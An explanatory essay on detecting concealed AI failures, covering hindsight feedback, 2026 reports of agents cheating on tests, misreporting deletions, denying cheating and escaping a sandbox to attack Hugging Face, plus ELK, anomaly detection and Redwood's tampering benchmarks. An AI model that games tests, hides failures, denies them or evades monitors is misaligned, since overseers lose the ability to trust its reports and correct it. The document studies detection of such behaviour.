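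A customer might ask a shop's AI assistant for a heater for a large hall and get an enthusiastic recommendation for one that is too small. The customer might rate this answer 9 out of 10, but rate an honest "we don't stock one that size" only 5. After a simulated winter in a cold hall, the rating for the bad recommendation might fall to 2 and the rating for the honest answer rise to 6, so training on the later ratings would favour honesty.

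Now suppose the heater is large enough but gives off an odourless gas that slightly raises the risk of cancer, and nobody ever traces the illnesses to it. The simulated winter is warm and comfortable. The customer gives a rating of 9 both before and after the simulation, and would do the same after a simulated century. Hindsight adds later observations, but if a harmful outcome and a harmless one are observationally identical, those later observations are the same too, so the harm can't make their ratings differ.

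A simulation could reveal more than the customer would ever find out, because whoever runs it can look inside and check, for example, the gas level in the hall. But someone has to include gas in the simulation and choose to report it, so this works only for dangers that people already suspect. If a learned model produces the simulation, people can't simply look up the gas level. Like the predictor in the vault, the model may contain the information without displaying it.

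Approval in advance and feedback after the event therefore remove different incentives.

| Case | Approval in advance | Feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading answer that the user later regrets | No help if the answer looks good | Discourages it |
| A camera blocked now for a gain later | Discourages it | Helps only if the simulation reveals the gain |
| A harmful answer that looks good and leaves no later sign | No help | No help |

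Hindsight also has a drawback in the second case, because it rewards an agent for making later observations look good. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer, for very capable systems, to combine approving steps in advance with other methods against single deceptive steps, such as better tools for human judges. That seems right when an agent can influence what people will later see. The argument for hindsight is stronger for today's shopping or travel advice, where the user soon discovers most mistakes.

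### Cheating in 2026

In 2026 tests on realistic work, some AI agents cheated far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test uses 25 scenarios, and the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

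One scenario resembles the software installer case. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The other team would eventually have noticed, and the testers noticed at once because they had set up the storage.

These rates count only the cheating that testers recognize. If an agent cheats in a share $r$ of its runs and the testers recognize a share $d$ of the cheating, the reported rate will be about $r \times d$. A reported rate of 0.8 percent could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of runs and the testers catch all of it, or that it cheats in 8 percent and they catch a tenth. Nothing suggests that the testers missed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating, but the reported rate alone can't rule it out. For a kind of cheating that nobody can recognize, $d$ is zero,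 so the reported rate is zero however often a model cheats.

The way auditors search for cheating can greatly affect how much they find. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, audited each of 1,518 records individually, and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. The models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the same benchmark, and another study had found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and counted cheating in different ways, so closer inspection doesn't explain the whole gap.

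Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest version of the instruction, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online towards searching the testing system itself. An auditor who checked only for online searches would have overestimated the improvement.

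Evaluators can make the counts reliable by planting opportunities to cheat that always leave a trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a well-known set of command-line tasks for agents. The method makes $d$ close to 1 for the planted opportunities, but doesn't count other kinds of cheating. Efroni also tests whether instructions prevent tricks that they don't mention, which comes closer to the question of unknown tricks, although these are unknown only to the person who wrote the instructions.

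### Silence about what went wrong

A model could improve on either cheating or failing to report problems without improving on both. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a published account of the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as losing data or getting around controls, in realistic browsing and computer work. A model that takes fewer such actions might still leave problems out of its reports.

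Suppose an agent can't finish a task because a file is missing, and its report doesn't mention this. The user is in the same position as the installer's overseer, who couldn't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, since it might just tend to write short summaries. This omission is easy to uncover because anyone who opens the folder can see that the file is missing. If the evidence is harder to reach, the user may have to ask the agent what happened.

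Asking a model whether it cheated may not help, though. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to the cheating when asked. The testers had other evidence of it, without which they could not have told false denials from true ones. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI calls for ways to audit a model that go beyond examining its written reasoning.

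Discovering a failure doesn't necessarily end it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated 94 percent of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Other agents can therefore copy a cheat even after it has been rejected, so occasional discovery may deter cheating less than a calculation for a single agent suggests.

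This kind of spread also makes lasting secrecy harder, because it leaves many traces. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face made the attack public within the month. The agents had a strong enough incentive to target the scorer, but their actions did not stay hidden from others.

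### Judging misalignment that nobody has observed

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe even though their tests might have missed something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's most capable models, argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an assessment of the current ones. Both kinds of evidence would miss misalignment that a model hid perfectly. If an earlier model had done this, its record would look like a safe model's and would count in favour of the claim.

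How much a clean record should reassure people depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a model is misaligned, and let $d$ now be the probability that the tests would reveal it. If an aligned model never raises a false alarm, the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 percent. If the model passes tests that would find the problem nine times in ten, the probability falls to 1.1 percent, but if the tests would find it only one time in five, the probability falls only to 8.2 percent. If the tests have no chance of finding it, the probability stays at 10 percent however many of them the model passes.

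METR, which evaluates AI systems, has doubts about this quantity. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

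Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Limited ability is a better reason when the concern is concealment, because people can test for it without having to catch a model hiding something. If a model does badly on easier tasks that need the same skills, they can conclude that it couldn't fake a camera feed for years or take over a company unnoticed.

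The argument still depends on observation, because a model might do worse on those tests than it could. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations, noting that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The argument also holds only while models have these limits, so a developer that relies on it has to repeat the tests with each more capable model and have another argument ready by the time one passes.

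## Whether the system itself tracks the hidden difference

Tests of a model's abilities don't show what it has already computed about a particular situation. Two outcomes that look the same on camera might produce different computations inside the model, and anyone who could read that difference wouldn't have to wait for a visible mistake. The ELK report gave a reason to expect such a difference, which is that a predictor must somehow represent a hack to predict what the hacked camera will show. That argument is fairly strong for the hack itself, but weaker for what happens to the diamond afterwards.

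### A predictor that loses the diamond

The post *Is ELK enough?* describes a hypothetical plan that permanently rigs every sensor in the vault, much like the delusion box. The sensors then report what they would have reported if the vault's AI system had never acted, so they show a diamond on a pedestal.

To forecast those readings before the switch, the predictor needs a variable for the position of the real diamond, because the picture depends on it. After the switch, the readings no longer depend on the real diamond but on the simulated one, which behaves just as the real one would have if nobody had touched it. A predictor that keeps no more variables than it needs could therefore stop tracking the real diamond and use the same variable for the simulated one.

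An honest reporter translates that variable into an answer, so when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, it answers yes, even if a thief stole the diamond an hour after the switch. The predictor has no information about the real diamond, so this reporter isn't a human simulator and isn't withholding anything.

The post argues only that such a predictor would be accurate and slightly more efficient, not that real predictors are likely to work this way. A network trained mostly on ordinary vaults may never learn a shortcut for permanent fakes, and might keep modelling the real room because the same computation runs on every input. But a method that has to work in the worst case can't rely on that.

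If the predictor doesn't track the real diamond, people can instead ask the reporter whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor can stop tracking the diamond without making worse predictions only if it has information that the sensors will stay rigged. So an honest reporter should answer the question about tampering correctly, even when it gives the wrong answer about the diamond.

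That question can fail too. Suppose the plan is to build a successor smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the successor will do, but it can predict that the sensors will go on showing a diamond, just as someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. The predictor may therefore never compute whether the successor tampers with the sensors. People would have to ask instead whether the plan creates an AI system that could tamper with the sensors.

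In both cases some question exposes the plan, but each new question is further from what people wanted to know. The post warns that there may be many more such cases, and that people would need to know all the right questions before trusting a "yes" about the diamond. ARC's broader question of why the scene looks normal might cover several cases at once, since "because a successor will make sure of it" isn't the usual reason, but asking it still requires the predictor to represent some reason.

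### What would count as knowing

Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they don't define knowledge. The question must be about something real, with observable effects that people roughly understand. That thing must also matter for the model's loss, and some feature of the model's computation must reliably vary with it and lower the loss by doing so.

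The most specific condition requires the model's main output, here the predicted footage, to do significantly better in the actual world than in a world where the model's wrong answer would have been right. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond from the rigged vault and the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond.

| Question | Actual world | World where the other answer is right | Does the forecast do worse there? |
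|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Stolen, sensors rigged | Still there, sensors rigged | No, the picture is the same |
| Has anyone rigged the sensors? | Stolen, sensors rigged | Stolen, sensors working | Yes, the pedestal is empty |

The predictor's success is therefore evidence that it has information about the rigging, but not evidence that it has information about the diamond. By these criteria, its wrong answer about the diamond would not be a clear failure of ELK. Christiano and colleagues stress that the criteria aren't necessary for knowledge, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

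Harms that no check could reveal may not meet the condition about observable effects. If the predictor forecasts only what people will observe, and a harm doesn't change what they observe, then the harm doesn't affect the loss either. ELK could still expose the steps that set up the concealment, but it may not help reveal what is concealed.

Developers could give the predictor more to forecast, such as which stones turn up at diamond auctions. The real diamond's location would then affect its loss again. People wouldn't need to watch the auctions themselves, because the extra data would serve only to keep the diamond in the predictor's model. A sufficiently thorough fake would have to cover the auctions as well.

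### Harm without a plotter

One commenter on the post replied that an AI system can't exploit what it doesn't know. If it has no information about the real diamond, it can't use that information in a treacherous turn, where a system behaves well until it can safely act against people. The commenter also asked why, in the successor case, the existing system hadn't applied safety techniques when building the successor.

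The answer was that the predictor is only part of the system. A separate planner chooses the actions, and it might prepare a theft that the predictor never represents. Another participant compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text alone. Knowing how the planner found its plan would make the trick much easier to spot.

Developers could give the reporter information from the planner by building the predictor, planner and reporter on shared layers of one network, or by feeding the planner's activations into the reporter. The discussion ended with a narrower claim than the post's original one, that solving ELK for the predictor isn't enough if people can't inspect the planner.

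A planner that simply searches for plans the reporter approves can pick a secretly bad one without any motive. So when someone else asked why such a planner would choose a secretly bad plan at all, the reply was right only about deliberate plotting. Suppose the search tries a billion plans at random, of which 10 protect the diamond and 30 permanently rig the sensors and lose the diamond. If the reporter approves all 40 and the search picks one of them at random, it picks a bad plan three times out of four, though no part of the system has any information about where the diamond ends up. A truthful answer about tampering would rule out the 30 bad plans.

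### Testing for the normal reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, describes an approach that doesn't depend on finding the right question. Developers start with cases where they are confident nobody tampered with anything. In these cases the predictor keeps forecasting a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from several cameras match, and almost nothing changes over time. The developers look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces this pattern. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new plan, they test whether the same explanation applies.

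The explanation has to refer to the predictor's computation, and not just state that developers trained it to match reality. One such explanation is that the predictor represents a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light towards the camera in the same way from one frame to the next. That explanation fails if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames.

Even an atom-for-atom copy of the diamond would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond normally stay where they are because small disturbances aren't strong enough to move them. Here the disturbance was enormous, and someone arranged for it to end in the same configuration. ARC suggests that an action which leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason might count as not stealing it.

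Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, whereas this method flags unusual processing. A plan can pass or fail depending on whether the diamond appears for the usual reason, however strange or familiar the plan looks.

A real network would probably have many overlapping reasons for predicting a diamond, and developers wouldn't know which ones involve tampering. In ARC's simplest version, reason $k$ accounts for a probability $p_k$ of a predicted diamond in the training cases. Developers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they are confident is larger than the share due to tampering. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

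$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

A new plan is rejected if any plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond appears. The table gives two invented sets of training cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent.

| Reason the diamond appears | Share when robberies are common | Share when robberies are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.4% |
| A door stops the thief | 9.5% | 0.5% |
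| Someone rigs the camera | 0.5% | 0.1% |

When robberies are common, a plausibly good set can leave out the rigged camera but not the door, so the test rejects plans that rig the camera and accepts plans that use the door. When robberies are rare, a plausibly good set can leave out both, so the test rejects both kinds of plan.

That is a serious drawback, because people want the vault's AI system to find defences they haven't seen before. ARC's proposed remedy uses two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally, both readings look right because the diamond is safe. This is still the reason when a new defence protects the diamond, but not when a thief fakes both readings. Developers could therefore test whether the sensors agree for the normal reason, while still allowing the system to protect the diamond in unusual ways. ARC put this idea aside until it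 had a better account of what an explanation is.

The predictor that reuses its diamond variable would be difficult for this method. After the switch, that variable produces the predicted picture much as it did before, so a test of only this last step might detect nothing unusual. The explanation would have to include the earlier computation that made it safe to ignore the real diamond.

ARC also hopes the method would work on models that hide their goals. Such a model might answer honestly in training because it needs people's trust, then answer falsely later to help a rebellion. The same parts of the network could produce both kinds of answer, but the honest ones vary with the model's beliefs and the false ones with its strategy. An alarm at the first false answer would be valuable, though it might come too late if people can't safely shut the system down then.

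Most of the method has yet to be developed. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that nobody would find a way to produce explanations automatically. It proposed some small test problems, one of which uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that moves diagonally across this grid, one cell every four steps. One sensor is at (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), so a glider that passes the first reaches the second 200 steps later.

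In every training case where the sensors fire 200 steps apart, a single glider has passed both. In the test cases, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings are identical, so a detector has to find the difference in the predictor's computation. ARC expects that the predictor would learn the rules well enough only if it also had to forecast other things, such as the whole grid. ARC thinks that training a classifier directly on the predictor's computation should solve problems like this one, but that solving them by anomaly detection would be much harder.

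### A composite number that passes for prime

Testing for the normal reason requires an efficient way to tell that reason from the others. ARC uses the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime, to illustrate how such a way could be lacking. The number passes the test if, for a random number $a$ smaller than $n$, dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$.

Primes always pass. Most composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, fail within a few attempts. For example, 15 passes with $a = 4$ but fails with $a = 2$, because $2^{15}$ leaves a remainder of 8. A few composites, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

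The reason is a coincidence between its factors. If $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents $p-1$ are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

$$a^{560} = (a^2)^{280} = (a^{10})^{56} = (a^{16})^{35}$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes, and multiplying by $a$ shows that $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. The remainders also match if one of the primes divides $a$, because both are then zero. The difference $a^{561} - a$ is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561, which means 561 always passes.

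A number $n$ without repeated prime factors passes for every $a$ exactly when $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for each of its prime factors $p$. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

Suppose people know primes only as "the numbers that pass". They ask an AI system for a number between 4 and 1,000 that passes for every $a$ and is divisible by 3. No prime fits, so the system returns 561, the only number that does. Passing the test corresponds to a camera showing smiling people, being prime corresponds to the people being real and happy, and 561 corresponds to a rigged camera. When a request is hard to meet honestly, a search can return an exception even if such exceptions are extremely rare among ordinary cases.

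A better test shows that 561 is composite. Dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 because it is one more than 8 × 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1. The Rabin-Miller test checks for numbers like 67, and repeating it with random values of $a$ makes it very unlikely that a composite will pass.

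Primality is therefore not a real example of two mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart, and ARC didn't know of one. ARC is concerned because people had the Fermat test long before they had a better one, and they have no obvious way to turn the first into the second automatically. Gradient descent, which trains a network by many small adjustments, might likewise find an excellent predictor without finding anything that could tell real success from faked success. ARC guessed there was a 20 percent chance that some precise version of the claim "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

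If real and faked success were as hard to tell apart as primes and Carmichael numbers are with only the Fermat test, rewarding a reporter for honesty wouldn't help. Training can't produce a reporter that recognizes tampering if no efficient procedure for recognizing it exists. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would have the same limit. People might understand every step of the computation and still have no practical way to tell whether a predicted smile belonged to a real person.

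This is worse than a predictor that loses track of the diamond. That predictor still represents the tampering, so asking the right question would reveal it. Here, the question about tampering has no efficient answer either. ARC thinks an AI system might competently disempower humanity without knowing, in any useful sense, that it was doing so. ARC finds this extremely weird, but would not accept that the system "didn't know" as an excuse, because nobody has a clear enough definition of knowledge.

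The analogy may be too pessimistic about people and diamonds. Being prime is a property with little internal structure, whereas a person has a body, a past and effects on everything nearby. A system that predicts people well might need a detailed model of how they work, which could make it impossible for the system to confuse a real person with a fake. This is still an unproven intuition. ARC suggests checking whether AI systems have such models, and watching for signs that honest answers about the world are becoming harder for them to give.

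### Learning from failed tampering

In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used the four datasets of *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* to try to detect tampering from the internals of language models. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector to distinguish real successes from fake ones.

One dataset is a version of the vault written in Python. A "protector" and a "robber" take turns modifying a list that initially contains a diamond. The program then reports the highest shine and the highest hardness of any item in the vault, and prints a description of the contents. In one fake success, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and replaces the functions that report shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still look right.

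Another dataset contains programs and tests. One program is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing scores 50 percent. The simple baselines in the table are models trained directly on the easy cases or on the measurements.

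| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and description of the contents | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Texts rewritten according to hidden conditions | Whether the new text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on correct answers |
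| Correctness of programs | Test results | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how good the diamond results were. According to its discussion and its summary of results, the best techniques almost matched a detector trained on correct answers, but according to the section on individual results, none came close.

The most successful technique overall used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researchers trained it to separate easy cases, where they knew there was no tampering, from hard cases, where the measurements disagreed. They then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. Sometimes the probe had learned to recognize tampering in general, so it could identify the cases where tampering had made the measurements look good, even though its training included no labeled examples of this.

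The idea is that failed tampering tends to leave conflicting readings, whereas when an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails, every camera shows an empty pedestal. A plan that involves tampering could therefore have produced conflicting readings, which an honest plan usually couldn't. A good predictor might represent that possibility even when the plan succeeds.

The Redwood researchers weren't sure that this idea was fully coherent. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail, like the plan with the hash, which just cuts the power if anyone changes a step. The approach also can't distinguish an AI system that tampers with the sensors from one that protects them from somebody else, because the measurements could conflict in both cases.

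The techniques did worse on the rewritten texts and the programs, where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. That fits the argument, but the models also had more trouble predicting the measurements in those two datasets, which could explain the poor results just as well.

None of the fakes came from an AI system under pressure to avoid the detector. Training would normally discourage conflicting measurements by giving them a lower reward, so the system might produce plenty of successful fakes but very few failed ones for a probe to learn from. The researchers suggest staging partial tampering, or training another version of the model to tamper less carefully in a safe environment. Both methods would help most against concealment that resembles something people can already imitate.

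Researchers have since kept looking for information inside models. Friedl and colleagues cite 2025 work that trains language models to explain activations. The 2026 study of cheating in open-weight models found an imperfect warning signal inside them. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still hoped others would work on benchmarks like Redwood's and on training methods that use interpretability for feedback.

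### What training on answers can't guarantee

Developers could reward the model for correct answers without looking inside it, and hope that it will be honest elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues' central theorem is about this approach. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the variables in a situation affect one another, the agent's decision and its reward.

A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer gives the value the agent considers most likely given what it has observed. For example, a football referee whose assistants are right 99 percent of the time is honest when he relies on them, even if they mislead him. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding correct answers then also rewards honest ones, at least in training.

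Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training examples. Two different goals would earn a model full reward:

$$U = 1 \text{ if the answer is the most likely truth}, \qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if the answer matches the engineer's label}$$

In training, the same answers maximize both $U$ and $\tilde U$. The best answers differ only for bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, just as the honest reporter and the human simulator differ only on footage that would fool a person. If the training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one that pursues $\tilde U$.

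Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely it is. It would still apply to a method that produced honest agents in 999 of 1,000 runs. Such a method would fail ARC's worst-case standard, but a developer deciding whether to use it would mainly want to know the failure rate.

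The result is also limited to methods that rely "only on behaviour", and the formal theorem is narrower than this one-sentence summary suggests. The proof assumes that, as far as the developers know, the method could output any of the agents that perform equally well in training. This excludes a method that inspects activations and rejects agents that predict the evaluator's judgements. It also excludes a method that sees only behaviour but reliably favours simpler agents, if the honest agent happens to be simpler.

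The proof also relies mainly on indifference. The result is still useful because it shows that a successful method needs some reason to favour the honest agent beyond its answers in training. It doesn't show that such a reason is hard to find.

An evaluator's mistakes during training favour dishonesty only if the agent can learn their pattern. If the mistakes are unpredictable, honesty may still be the best strategy. For example, a tired engineer who mislabels programs at random does less damage than a careful one who always misses the same type of bug.

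Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model of the world contains the variables in the developers' questions. A predictor that has stopped tracking the real diamond violates this assumption, because "where is the diamond?" no longer refers to anything in its model. They ask what an honest answer would be in that case, and leave the question open.
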